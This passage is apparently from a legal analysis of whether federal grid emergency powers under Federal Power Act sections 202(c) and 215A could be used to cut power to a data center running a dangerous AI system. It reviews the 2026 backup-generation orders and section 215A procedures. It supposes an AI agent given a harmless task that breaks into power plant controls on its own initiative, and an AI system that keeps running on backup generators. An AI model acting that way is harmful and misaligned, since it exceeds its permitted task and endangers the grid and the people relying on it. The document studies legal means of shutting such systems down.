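On the most convincing reading, the Secretary may decide where scarce power must go, even if others are cut off as a result. This reading gives "require" its ordinary meaning and gives effect to "such." If a heat wave left PJM short of power, the Secretary could order delivery to everyone in the affected area except one data center until there was enough for everyone. Since someone would have to lose power, a court might even let the Secretary choose that data center because officials thought it dangerous. Robinson's narrow view of the "public interest" in the Richmond case would count against relying on that reason.

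It is less certain that the Secretary could order the utility to disconnect the data center during the same shortage. A practical judge might accept the different phrasing because the effect would be the same, but a stricter one would object that the statute does not mention disconnection and that states regulate service to retail customers. A careful Secretary would therefore write the order as a list of required deliveries.

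Cutting off a site whose load endangers the grid is somewhat harder to justify, because the utility may have enough power for everyone. The Secretary would have to argue that the cutoff, like clearing vegetation, is needed to keep electricity flowing to other customers. That is a plausible extension of the text if the danger is real and milder measures would not work.

A reading that barred the Secretary from ever causing a cutoff would be too strict. It would stop the Secretary from sending scarce power to a munitions plant if another customer had to go without it, which is hard to reconcile with a section Congress wrote after the shortages of the First World War.

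Only the weakest reading covers an outside threat. It would let the Secretary order any change to the power system that might help with any emergency. "Require delivery" would have to include "forbid delivery", even on a grid with enough power for everyone. If the data center had its own generators, "require generation" would also have to include "forbid generation", and the order would go to a company that may not be an "entity" under the department's own regulations.

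## The 2026 orders that let grid operators move data centers to backup power

In January 2026 the Department of Energy began issuing section 202(c) orders that let grid operators tell data centers to run on their own generators when power is about to run short. A data center that complies draws less electricity from the grid, or none, but its computers stay on. These orders came closer to cutting off a customer than any the department had issued before.

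### Wright's letter of January 22

Energy Secretary Wright offered these orders to grid operators as Winter Storm Fern approached. In a letter published as the Department of Energy's *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026), he invited them to report an expected emergency, "even merely by phone call". If the facts justified it, he would let them direct backup generators to run as a last resort before EEA 3, the highest alert level. He thought it would be wrong to make military installations and hospitals run their backup early in an emergency. He let the operators decide the order in which to call on everyone else.

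The letter puts the available backup generation at "tens of gigawatts". A Department of Energy press release from the same day, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026), gives a nationwide estimate of more than 35 gigawatts. That is about a quarter of what the PJM region uses on a hot evening in May. Neither document gives the share at data centers.

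Wright had already used the figure in December. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Wright complained the generators were "just sitting there" and dismissed the pollution rules that kept them idle. Those rules help explain why the owners needed an order, since the EPA allows emergency engines to run for only 50 hours in non-emergency situations. The Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), issued on February 4, confirmed that emissions and running hours under its storm orders would not count toward such limits. A power company had asked about ordinary power plants, and the department extended the answer to the backup generation orders.

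### The Winter Storm Fern orders

ERCOT applied first, on January 24. It expected demand of about 84,000 megawatts on the following Monday morning, above its winter record of 80,560. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asked for authority to direct customers whom the department would identify to use their backup generators "instead of grid power". ERCOT did not ask for authority to disconnect them.

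Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* that evening. It let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites, and required those generators to operate. Wright told ERCOT and the "backup generation resources," which must mean the generators' owners, to comply. The department issued the order to a grid operator but was also claiming authority over customers. Its own 1981 regulations probably do not extend to customers.

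Wright's finding was also broad. He declared that an emergency existed "this winter across the continental United States", a claim that would be hard to defend after the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Campbell coal plant. But the order lasted only until January 27, and ERCOT could use it only during EEA 3 or just before it.

The department amended the order the next day. ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026) quotes the new version, which replaced "as a last resort" with the condition that ERCOT first use all its available market services except those that steady the grid's frequency.

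Under the notice, ERCOT would email each affected customer, which would then have to switch promptly to its own generators. If ERCOT had not approved a generator to run in step with the grid, the customer could comply only by disconnecting part of its load from the grid and powering that part itself. ERCOT added that its instructions would go only to customers and were not intended to require any action by their utilities "even if the Customer does not comply".

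On January 26, the Department of Energy issued similar orders to PJM and Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas. Duke had asked for permission to let backup units exceed pollution limits, and *Order No. 202-26-07* gave it the power to direct those units. *Order No. 202-26-06* required PJM to act "in collaboration with its Transmission Owners", the companies that own the high-voltage lines.

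PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) set out what would happen in a shortage of generating capacity:

1. PJM declares the first alert level a day ahead and notifies the department.
2. At the second level, it calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use and appeals to the public.
3. It deploys its remaining resources but does not yet lower the voltage, because it counts that option as part of its reserves.
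4. It warns the transmission owners and then tells them how much relief it expects from backup generators.
5. The transmission owners work with local utilities, which contact the data centers.
6. PJM declares EEA 3 once the transmission owners report that they have tried to reach the data centers.

PJM stressed that running the generators was a requirement, yet the last step describes utilities as "seeking" their use, which sounds more like making a request than opening a circuit breaker. PJM also told utilities to deal with retail customers "consistent with law", and it expected to coordinate with states on their emergency procedures for retail service. It evidently did not assume that the federal order overrode those procedures.

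### The order of May 18

A spring heat wave led to Order No. 202-26-23. Many power plants close for maintenance in spring, and PJM projected 40,400 megawatts of generation outages for Monday, May 18. It forecast demand of about 135,000 megawatts on Monday and Tuesday evenings, with less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at Monday's peak. Maryland and Virginia were under particular strain because transmission lines could carry only a limited amount of power into the area. These figures come from PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), which it sent to Wright on Sunday, May 17.

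Wright signed the order on Monday. This time he limited the emergency to PJM's region and to the three days from May 18 through May 20. PJM could direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run, but only as a last resort before declaring EEA 3, or during an EEA 3. The sites could shut their generators down gradually when the alert conditions ended. PJM had one day to send the Department of Energy a list of any generators it had directed to run.

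The order exempted any generator "serving a critical reliability or backup need". Its examples include generators at defense sites, hospitals, air traffic control facilities, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and natural gas pipelines. The general phrase could be read to exempt every backup generator, since they all serve some backup need. PJM had said in January that the same exemption required "fact-specific analysis". A data center that runs a hospital's records or a military system could make a good case for being exempt.

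### What PJM asked for and did not get

PJM asked for authority to tell customers to switch to backup power. It also asked twice, in nearly the same words, that the order "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers from utility power, so that the sites would transfer automatically to backup. When a data center with automatic backup loses its outside supply, its own equipment starts the generators, so a utility could force the switch by opening a breaker, whether or not the owner cooperated.

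PJM did not explain why it wanted this permission in writing, but liability is a likely reason. A utility that disconnects a paying customer before load shedding begins could face claims for breach of contract or of state rules, and for damage if the generators failed to start.

Wright did not include the permission. His order requires the generators to run and lets PJM "call upon" transmission owners and local distribution companies to "implement this order as needed". Its summary of PJM's application omits the request to disconnect anyone.

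PJM could still argue that "implement" covers opening a breaker. If a data center ignores an instruction to run its generators, cutting the outside supply is an obvious way to force it to start them. But the order places the move to backup power "before firm load interruption", meaning before utilities cut off customers who have not agreed to it. Disconnecting an unwilling data center would be hard to distinguish from firm load interruption, even if the site had its own generators.

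The drafting history also counts against PJM. The January order to PJM mentioned only transmission owners. PJM's May application added distribution companies, and so did Wright's May order. The department seems to have adopted one change that PJM wanted and left out the other. Wright may have thought the omitted power unlawful, unwise or unnecessary. But the department had only a day to respond and reused much of its January text, so the omission does not prove that he considered the request and refused it.

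The application also included a request to use backup generators when the grid was close to certain transmission limits, or during any level of energy emergency alert. Wright's order mentions that request but conditions the generators' use on a level 3 alert (EEA 3).

The order lets PJM direct the operation of generators, and it uses the word "curtailment" only for voluntary reductions under existing reliability rules. Utility Dive was therefore wrong about the legal power when it reported that under the order PJM "can curtail data centers and other large loads" that have backup generation, though it fairly described the effect on the grid, which has less load to supply once a site switches. Wittenberg more accurately wrote that the January orders could force data centers to use their backup generators.

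### The orders of summer and fall

The department kept issuing these orders through the summer and into October. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 13 issued to grid operators by mid-November, not counting extensions. Seven went to PJM, three to Duke, two to SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, and one to ERCOT. From mid-July, the orders also covered ordinary power plants.

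In late June PJM expected demand to reach about 162,860 megawatts on July 2. The Department of Energy issued it an order on June 30 and extended that order on July 3 with *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). The extension's main paragraph no longer limits the authority to generators at data centers and other large sites. Read alone, it would cover any backup generator outside the exempted categories, although the explanation before it still refers to large customers.

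The extension does not include the permission PJM had sought in May. This table compares what five of the orders provide about utilities.

| Order | In force (2026) | Role of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 202-26-01, ERCOT | January 24–27 | None; ERCOT directs the generators |
| 202-26-06, PJM | January 26–31, extended to February 2 | PJM acts "in collaboration with" transmission owners |
| 202-26-07, Duke | January 26–30, extended to February 3 | Duke, itself a utility, directs the generators |
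| 202-26-23, PJM | May 18–20 | PJM may call on transmission owners and distribution companies to implement the order |
| 202-26-33A, PJM | July 3–7 | As in May, and PJM also acts "in collaboration with" these companies |

None of the five orders expressly permits a utility to disconnect a data center so that it switches to backup power. The Department of Energy's summary of PJM's next order, 202-26-35 of July 14, uses similar terms. It describes PJM working with utilities to direct the generators and does not mention disconnecting anyone.

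### Whether any data center had to switch

The clearest record of backup generators running under the 2026 orders comes from Florida. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026), about 300 megawatts of backup generation helped the state's grid on February 2. More than 100 local entities took part, and a Florida utility confirmed that hundreds of Publix grocery stores used their generators during the cold weather. The department did not name a data center among the participants.

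The Florida orders were also different. According to the department's summaries, they authorized certain backup units within the utilities' service areas to exceed pollution limits. The summaries don't mention requiring customers to switch to backup power. Some or all of the stores may have volunteered.

In January, PJM expected to get through Winter Storm Fern without using its new procedure. Grid operators did declare 26 energy emergency alerts during the storm, two of them at EEA 3, according to testimony reported by Power Magazine. In May, PJM called on customers around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia who had agreed to reduce their load, a step that comes before backup generation. Of the events PJM has described, it came closest to using backup generators on July 2. Conditions that evening "nearly compelled" PJM to direct their use, according to the department's extension order, which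 implies that it did not.

SPP is the most likely exception. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026) records that SPP had issued alerts at levels 3 and 2 on July 20, the day it received the order, so it may have met the conditions for directing backup generators immediately. The department's summary does not indicate whether it did.

As far as these records show, no grid operator has ordered a data center to switch to backup power. The operators' reports to the department would show whether any has, but the orders do not require anyone to publish those reports.

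### Support for a cutoff during a shortage

The backup generation orders still help a Secretary who wants to take a data center off the grid when power is short. They treat a private generator behind a customer's meter as "generation" the Secretary may require, even if it cannot send power to the grid. They also put the burden of a shortage on a chosen group of customers. PJM told Wright that moving data centers to backup could help it avoid cutting off homes. In Texas, the department identified which data centers ERCOT could direct.

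If Wright issues an order during the next heat wave with the wording PJM wanted, it would let utilities disconnect particular customers, but it would have a better basis in the statute's text than most cutoffs. The government could argue that section 202(c) lets the Secretary require a data center to generate electricity, and that disconnecting it is how the utility makes it do so. It could add that the electricity this frees would go to other customers, which fits the Secretary's authority to require "delivery". The order would also fit the Campbell ruling far better than the coal plant orders do, because it would respond to an immediate shortage and last a few days.

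The exemptions for hospitals and 911 call centers could also help the government, because they show that the department already treats customers differently according to what they do. If it can spare a site because its work is vital, it may also be able to take a site off grid power first because its work is dangerous. That argument has some force when somebody has to give up grid power anyway. But the exemptions protect people who would be hurt if the power failed, as utilities do when they spare hospitals during load shedding, and are not meant to punish or stop anyone's use of electricity.

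The department can issue these orders quickly. Its Fern orders took just under five hours on average to issue, and one took less than three. If the law allowed a shutdown order, issuing one would not have to take long.

### Why the orders do little to stop a dangerous AI system

A backup generation order keeps a data center's computers running. It requires the owner to start the generators, while officials trying to stop a dangerous AI system would need the generators off. It also makes them easier to run, because the hours do not count toward pollution limits. The government's best textual argument for disconnecting a site in a shortage is that the cutoff makes the site generate its own power. That argument hurts the government's case for a cutoff meant to stop an AI system, because a site that generates its own power can keep the system running.

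The orders' conditions also don't fit the outside-threat example, in which the grid has ample reserves and no grid operator would be approaching EEA 3. If there happened to be a shortage, the authority to move the site to backup would end when the shortage did. PJM would also decide whether to use that authority, since the orders allow grid operators to direct generators but don't require them to. In his letter, Wright told grid operators to choose sites for "the greatest benefit to the bulk power system", which depends on where a site is and how much power it draws, not on what its computers are doing.

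An official might try to use a real shortage as a pretext to have the utility disconnect a suspect data center, but this could shut down only the part of the site that its backup power cannot supply. When ERCOT invited other customers to opt in, it asked for both their total load and their backup capacity, which need not match. If a site uses 100 megawatts and its generators can supply 60, a full disconnection would shut down some of its equipment, but the owner could use the 60 megawatts to keep the dangerous system running. The orders also do not expressly allow utilities to disconnect the site.

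## Section 215A: attacks and solar storms that threaten the grid

The government has a stronger argument that it may cut off customers' power under section 215A than under section 202(c), because the "emergency measures" section 215A allows could well include doing so. But section 215A applies only to attacks and solar storms, and only if they harm the grid or are about to.

### Why Congress added a second emergency power

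An attack on the grid may not cause a shortage at first. Hackers can have access to a utility's computers for a long time while every power plant runs normally. The most useful orders at that stage might be to search for hostile software or to disconnect control systems from the internet. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* (Stockton 2018), a study by a former Pentagon official for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, suggests both. Section 202(c) is a poor fit for these orders because neither is an order to generate, deliver, interchange or transmit electricity.

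In April 2013, before Congress enacted section 215A, attackers fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. In December 2015, less than three weeks after the section became law, hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine. Ukrainian utilities restored power quickly by sending workers to run the infected substations by hand, but Stockton points out that this would have failed if the attackers had also destroyed the equipment or targeted the workers.

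Congress had been considering a power of this kind since at least 2010, when the House passed a grid security bill, H.R. 5026. Under the version that a Senate committee reported that September, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5026* (2010), the President would have sent a written directive to FERC, "either directly or through the Secretary". The 2015 law kept the written directive but let the Secretary decide what to order. The House version also referred to "grid security vulnerabilities" as well as threats. Section 215A has no equivalent term and allows orders only in emergencies, so the Secretary cannot use it to make a utility fix a software weakness that nobody is about to exploit.

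The *FAST Act* (2015) created section 215A in the provision immediately after the one that amended section 202(c) to deal with pollution limits. So Congress was amending section 202(c) in the same Act, but it did not change the kinds of action that section authorizes. It authorized a wider range of measures only for attacks and solar storms, and it required the President to find that such an emergency exists.

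This is moderately good evidence against a very broad reading of section 202(c). If the Secretary could already order any change to the power system in response to any danger, section 215A would add little except extra steps and a shorter time limit. The government could reply that emergency powers often overlap, and the Department of Energy described section 215A as a supplement to section 202(c) in the Federal Register (2018). An attack that leaves a region short of power would qualify under both sections, but on the broadest reading of section 202(c), so would every other grid security emergency.

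### What counts as a grid security emergency

The definition has two branches, and each requires both an event and a harmful effect on the grid. The table follows the text in the U.S. Code.

| | Electronic attack, pulse or solar storm | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, or a geomagnetic storm | A direct physical attack |
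| Target | Electronic devices or communications networks that are essential to the reliability of critical or defense critical electric infrastructure | The critical or defense critical electric infrastructure itself |
| Effect | Disruption of those devices or networks, with significant adverse effects on the infrastructure's reliability | Significant adverse effects on the infrastructure's reliability |
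| Timing | Happening now, or in imminent danger of happening | The same |

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can disable electronics. It comes from a device, such as a nuclear weapon exploding high in the atmosphere. A geomagnetic storm occurs when material thrown off by the sun disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which creates currents in the ground that can damage large transformers.

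The definition has no equivalent of the "other causes" in section 202(c). Stockton notes that earthquakes, hurricanes and ice storms can black out several states without meeting it. A heat wave, a fuel shortage or a transformer that failed from old age would not meet it either. Even Winter Storm Uri would not have been a grid security emergency.

The required effect on the grid excludes even more. If criminals used an AI system to empty bank accounts or shut down hospital computers, that would plainly be a malicious act using electronic communication. But it would not disrupt the devices that keep the grid reliable, so the President could not declare a grid security emergency over it. An outside threat by definition does not act on the power system, so it can never meet this requirement.

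The event must also affect equipment the statute covers. Critical electric infrastructure must be part of the bulk-power system, which excludes local distribution. One commenter on the 2018 rule asked the department to read "bulk-power system" as the industry's "bulk electric system", a narrower category that mostly starts at 100 kilovolts. The department declined and kept the statutory definition. Under either definition, a hacker who switched off neighborhood circuits in one city might cause a serious blackout without causing a grid security emergency, if the high-voltage system stayed stable.

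Defense critical electric infrastructure has no such limit, so it can include local lines anywhere in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia. An attack on a local line could therefore qualify if the line serves a designated military base, but not if it serves a shopping mall.

### When danger is imminent

The President can act before an attack if the danger is imminent, but the statute does not define "imminent". People constantly try to break into utilities' computers. According to Stockton, PJM's former chief executive put the number at 3,000 to 4,000 attempts a month at PJM alone. If each attempt created an imminent danger, the emergency would never end. The better reading is that both the attack and its significant effect on reliability must be imminent, since the word applies to the whole definition.

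Stockton proposes that officials weigh both how far an attacker has progressed, from preparing to gaining a presence in the network to causing damage, and how likely the attack is to produce a cascading blackout. He would also allow an emergency declaration for a narrower attack on a vital area such as Washington. He opposes publishing exact thresholds because an enemy could stay just below them or trick the President into declaring an emergency for no reason.

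He also argues for declaring an emergency early. In the 2003 Northeast blackout, failures spread across a large area in seconds, too fast for anyone in Washington to draft an order. To deal with the uncertainty, he would start with measures that nobody would regret if the attack never came, such as staffing backup control rooms, postponing maintenance and keeping more generation in reserve. This makes sense for the grid, but it gives little support to officials who want to disconnect a customer on thin evidence, because a mistaken disconnection causes the kind of harm that these measures avoid.

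Solar storms are easier to judge because satellites can measure them as they approach, so officials would have some warning and fairly good evidence. Officials could order grid operators to reduce the load on large transformers or temporarily disconnect them. Some customers might lose power as a result, but not because of anything they had done.

### From the President's finding to the order

Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days to write procedures for these orders. The department took more than two years, proposing rules in December 2016 and finishing them in January 2018.

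Once the Secretary has the President's written finding, the department's Emergency & Incident Management Council, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, meets and makes recommendations. Meanwhile the department tries to consult the industry, FERC, other federal and state agencies, and the governments of Canada and Mexico, whose grids connect with the American one. The Secretary then issues the order.

In a crisis, the Secretary can skip most of this process, but not the President's written finding. The statute requires consultation only "to the extent practicable", and the Code of Federal Regulations lets the Secretary use different procedures if the circumstances call for them.

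Utilities, grid operators and state officials commented on the proposed rule, and many wanted more say. One commenter asked the department to have the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which industry leaders work with the government, vet each order before the Secretary issued it. The department rejected this and other requests to narrow its authority because it wanted flexibility. It did add state agencies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the list of bodies it would try to consult.

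The department was vaguer about definitions and enforcement. Several commenters asked it to clarify key terms, including "emergency measures", and it responded with a definition that mostly repeats the statute. Others asked how it would enforce its orders. The U.S. Department of Energy's original proposal, *Grid Security Emergency Orders* (2016), said that the enforcement provisions in Part III of the Federal Power Act applied. The final rule mentions only "available enforcement authorities", and the department declined to settle specific questions about what those are. A utility that doubted an order was lawful therefore couldn't tell from the rule what it would risk by refusing to comply.

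A company that receives an order can ask the Secretary to clarify or reconsider it, for example because the order is technically impossible to carry out. In the meantime the order stays in force unless the Secretary suspends it.

The statute does not limit how many times the Secretary can renew a 15-day order. Keeping a data center off the grid for a year would take about 24 renewals, and the President would have to make a new written finding for each one.

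Renewing an emergency order requires the President to find either that the emergency "continues to exist" or that the emergency measure "continues to be required". The second option makes sense when an attack has ended but left the grid damaged. A president might also try to use it to prolong a shutdown after the danger to the grid had passed. That would conflict with the original grant of power, which covers measures to protect or restore reliability "during such emergency". A court could reconcile the renewal wording with the original grant by treating the emergency as lasting until the grid has recovered, which would let repairs continue but would not support a shutdown for some other purpose.

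### Load shedding as an emergency measure

The main textual problem with using section 202(c) to cut off power is that "require delivery" would have to include "forbid delivery". Section 215A avoids this problem because it lets the Secretary order "emergency measures", which the text does not limit to supplying electricity. The section's liability provisions also refer to any "action or omission" necessary to comply, so Congress evidently expected some orders to prohibit companies from doing things.

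Stockton includes load shedding among the orders the department should prepare in advance, because failing to shed load in time can be disastrous. A joint US and Canadian task force concluded that prompt load shedding would have kept the 2003 blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio.

He also recommends choosing which customers keep their power. Rotating blackouts spread the burden evenly, which is fair but may be unwise if an enemy is trying to disable a military base. Under "prioritized load shedding", utilities would keep supplying bases, hospitals and water systems while cutting off less important customers. He thinks government officials, and ultimately the President, should make those choices and take the blame for them.

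Utilities have also cut power before any damage occurred. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, Consolidated Edison shut off power to part of lower Manhattan because seawater does far more damage to live equipment. The shutdown let the company restore service much sooner. Stockton suggests studying similar shutdowns for use before an attack, though he is unsure how much they would help against hackers. Hostile software may not threaten particular equipment as predictably as a storm surge does.

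These examples make it reasonable to conclude that the Secretary could order utilities to cut power to customers in a grid security emergency. The order could name a single customer if cutting off that customer would protect the grid. For example, if computers in a data center were sending the commands that were tripping power plants, disconnecting the site might stop the attack, unless the computers switched to backup power and kept their internet connection.

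A measure ordered under section 215A must, however, serve the reliability of the grid. Suppose hackers attack substations in Ohio, the President declares a grid security emergency, and the Secretary uses the occasion to disconnect a data center in Oregon because its AI system seems dangerous to the public. The Secretary may order disconnections in such an emergency, but section 215A does not authorize this one because it does nothing for the grid's reliability.

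The Secretary would have some discretion, because the measures must be necessary "in the judgment of the Secretary". That wording would help in a dispute over how much load to shed or whether a milder step would work, but it does not let the Secretary substitute a different goal. The department has treated the goal as mandatory. When it explained why the 2018 rule would not significantly harm the supply, distribution or use of energy, it relied partly on the requirement that each order "protect or restore" the infrastructure. That was a routine statement in a rulemaking, not a considered legal opinion, but it fits the statute better than reading the goal as optional.

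A utility that obeyed a lawful order under section 215A would have more protection than under section 202(c). Actions necessary to comply do not count as violations of the Federal Power Act or of reliability standards, and section 202(c)'s protection from environmental liability also applies. A grossly negligent utility can lose these protections. As under section 202(c), they do not cover contract claims or a state's rules on retail service.

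### Whether a data center is a "user"

The Secretary can give orders only to NERC, its regional entities, and any "owner, user, or operator" of critical or defense critical electric infrastructure. The company that owns the high-voltage lines clearly qualifies. If a data center takes power directly from those lines, the Secretary can order that company to open the breakers, whether or not the data center itself is a "user".

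The question matters when disconnecting the data center from the grid is not enough, such as when the site has its own generators. The Secretary may then want to order the owner to turn off the generators or shut down the computers. The statute limits the purpose of orders and who can receive them, but it doesn't specify what equipment they may cover. So if the owner counts as a "user" and the computers are attacking the grid over the internet, an order to shut them down would have a reasonable basis in the text.

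In ordinary English, someone who draws hundreds of megawatts from the high-voltage system uses it. "User" also has to mean something different from "owner" and "operator", or Congress would not have needed the word. A very large data center affects the grid much more than a household does, which makes it a more natural recipient of an emergency order.

But the rest of section 215A mostly supports a narrower reading of "users". One provision requires FERC to help "owners, operators, or users" recover compliance costs that they cannot recover through the prices of "the electric energy or services sold by" them. This implies that users sell electricity or related services. A data center's lawyers would cite this provision first. The government might reply that a data center sells computing services, but FERC would have to provide the relief under its authority over wholesale and transmission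 rates, which does not extend to computing prices.

The provision on defense costs also suggests that "users" does not include customers at the end of the line. It describes such customers as the owners or operators of critical defense facilities that "rely upon" the infrastructure, rather than as users of it. This wording is not conclusive, because a customer can both rely on a power line and use it.

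Congress had used almost the same phrase ten years earlier, when it authorized mandatory reliability standards for users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system. Power companies have to follow those standards, but the owner of an office building is not expected to. The Department of Energy seems to have had similar recipients in mind in 2018. When it estimated the rule's effect on small businesses, it expected that the companies subject to orders would most likely be in the industry category for bulk power transmission and control. Stockton writes that the Secretary can issue these orders "only to power companies", but he also notes that the Act does not define "users" and that the department or a court might have to clarify the term.

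He regards the lack of emergency authority over transportation companies as a gap in the law, because replacement transformers would have to move by rail, barge and truck after an attack. Those companies all use electricity, so the gap would not exist if every customer were a "user". That reading is too wide, since it would also let the Secretary give emergency orders to nearly every business and household in the country.

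So a data center that only consumes electricity probably is not a "user". One that also sells power or reserves to the grid has a weaker argument that it isn't a user, because it looks more like the sellers in the cost provision. A company that owns a high-voltage substation might qualify as an "owner" if the substation is part of the bulk-power system and important enough to count as critical. The company would argue that equipment serving only its own site is not needed to run the wider network.

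The Secretary's authority over local utilities is also uncertain. A company that owns only distribution lines does not own critical electric infrastructure, but it buys power delivered over the high-voltage system and sells it to its customers, so it fits the word "user" much better than a data center does. Stockton thinks it might be reasonable to assume that the Secretary could give orders to local utilities that serve critical facilities. If a court disagreed, the Secretary could still order the transmission company to stop supplying the local utility's substation, but this might cut off a whole neighborhood along with the data center.

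### An intrusion that nobody intended

If a person uses an AI system to break into a power plant's controls, the act is as malicious as it would be with any other tool. The intrusion is harder to classify if a company gives an AI agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into the controls on its own initiative. The act uses electronic communication and may damage the grid, but no person intended harm.

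Two features of the law suggest that such an intrusion does not qualify. First, Congress named one event that nobody intends, the geomagnetic storm, but did not mention accidents or malfunctioning software. Second, the 2005 law on reliability standards defines a "cybersecurity incident" as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that disrupts, or is an attempt to disrupt, essential equipment. Section 215A takes several definitions from that law but uses only "malicious act". A judge who cares about such differences in wording would conclude that a suspicious event is not enough.

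The government could reasonably respond that an AI system commits a malicious act when it seeks out a utility's controls and starts disabling them. Computer security specialists routinely call software or network traffic malicious because of what it does, without knowing who is behind it. Under that usage, a court would not need to decide whether the system has a mind. This reading also fits the section's purpose, since the damage to the grid is the same either way.

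The department came close to dropping the need for intent for electromagnetic pulses. Its 2016 proposal said a pulse could be "accidental, incidental, or malicious", which would matter only if an accidental pulse could trigger an emergency. The explanation of the final rule left that sentence out. Even if the department had been right about pulses, its reasoning would not help much with computer intrusions, because the statute directly attaches "malicious act" to "using electronic communication".

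The answer probably depends on what the system was doing. If it was trying to disrupt the grid, even as a step toward some other goal, a court would likely accept the President's finding that the act was malicious. If it only scanned a network and accidentally crashed fragile old equipment, the act would be hard to call "malicious." The government could then turn to section 202(c), but only if the accident had caused or threatened a power shortage.

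In practice, the President may have to decide in the first hours of an intrusion, before investigators can tell whether a foreign government, a criminal or an unsupervised program is responsible. The President needs only an imminent danger of a malicious act with the required effects, and an unexplained intruder in the controls of several power plants would be strong evidence of that. A lack of human intent would become a bigger problem at the first renewal, when the government might know more.

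### AI data centers as critical defense facilities

Section 215A also gives the government a reason to keep some data centers running. It requires the Secretary to designate facilities that are critical to the defense of the United States and vulnerable to losing electricity supplied by an outside provider. Congress called for the first list within 180 days. *Grid Memo*, a leaked 2018 government document, shows that the work was still at an early stage more than two years later. The Department of Energy had started an analysis with five national laboratories and expected it to take at least 24 months.

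In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14299, which is mainly about building advanced nuclear reactors. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) says the order directs the Secretary of Energy to designate AI data centers as critical defense facilities if they are located at Energy Department sites or operated in coordination with them.

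The order's official text, the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), tells the Secretary only to "initiate the process for designating" such data centers "where appropriate", and it sets no deadline for finishing. It covers only data centers connected with the department's own facilities, so it excludes a commercial AI company's data center with no such link. The Secretary must still find that each site meets both statutory conditions, because a president cannot waive them by executive order.

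The reactors that the order promotes would make data centers harder to designate under the second condition, because a data center with its own reactor depends less on an outside provider. Much would depend on who owned the reactor. If a separate company owned it and sold its output to the data center, that company would be an external provider, and the site could still be vulnerable to losing that supply.

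The order also states that the electrical infrastructure needed to run these data centers "shall be considered" defense critical electric infrastructure. The statutory definition excludes equipment owned or operated by the owner or operator of the facility it serves. If the same company ran both the data center and its power plant, the plant would not qualify, regardless of the order. The order allows for this exclusion by applying the label only as appropriate and consistent with law.

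If the Secretary designates an AI data center, the lines that serve it can become defense critical electric infrastructure, even if they are ordinary distribution lines. An attack on them could justify a grid security emergency, and the Secretary could order their owner to keep them working. The data center's owners would have to pay the full extra cost of the measures taken under that order. If power ran short, officials would have a reason to supply the data center and cut off other customers.

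This is nearly the opposite of using section 215A to shut down a dangerous AI system. The executive order describes AI computing at national security sites as needing power that "cannot be disrupted by external threats or grid failures". If a Secretary designated a data center on that basis and then wanted to cut its power, the Secretary would have to explain the change.

Designation would not make a cutoff illegal, though. It gives the site no right to electricity, and the Secretary can revise the list. If the computers at a designated site were attacking the grid, disconnecting them could still be a measure to protect reliability. Designation might make it easier to order the local utility to act, because it brings local lines within the statute. The section would still not authorize a cutoff if the AI system endangered people without endangering the grid.

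### Whether any president has declared a grid security emergency

No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so the Secretary has apparently never issued an order under section 215A. This is not certain, because the President must notify congressional committees of the finding but does not have to publish it. The department expected such orders to be rare when it wrote its 2018 rule.

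Two other declarations are easy to mistake for one under section 215A. The first is Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency. According to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), he invoked the National Emergencies Act and blamed high prices on inadequate supply and infrastructure. He also mentioned hostile foreign actors. But high prices are not an attack or a solar storm, and a declaration under that act is not the written finding that section 215A requires.

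The second declaration, The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), has a more confusing name because section 215A also calls the high-voltage grid the "bulk-power system." Trump signed it on August 26, 2026, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which addresses foreign threats by controlling transactions and property. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, writes that the order lets the Secretary of Energy prohibit deals with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reported that manufacturers wanted to know how the rules would apply to software whose country of origin is hard to determine. The Secretary can use this power to keep a suspect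 transformer or control program off the grid, which is different from ordering a utility to disconnect a customer.

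## How a court would review a shutdown order

Under section 313 of the Federal Power Act, a data center owner who thinks a 202(c) order is unlawful must ask the agency to reconsider it before challenging it in court. The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

### The path under section 313

Section 313 refers to orders of "the Commission", which the Department of Energy interprets to mean itself when an order comes under section 202(c). A party harmed by an order has 30 days to request a rehearing, which in practice means written reconsideration. If the order named only the utility, the data center would have to intervene in the proceeding to become a party. Its rehearing request should include every objection it has, because a court will generally ignore any it left out.

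The department then has 30 days to act. If it does nothing, the law treats its silence as a denial. FERC used to get around this deadline by issuing orders that gave it more time, sometimes many months. The D.C. Circuit ended that practice in 2020 in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC*, a pipeline case under a nearly identical provision of the Natural Gas Act.

After the department denies rehearing, the challenger has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. Neither the rehearing request nor the petition suspends the order. To suspend it temporarily, the challenger needs a stay, which either the department or the court can grant.

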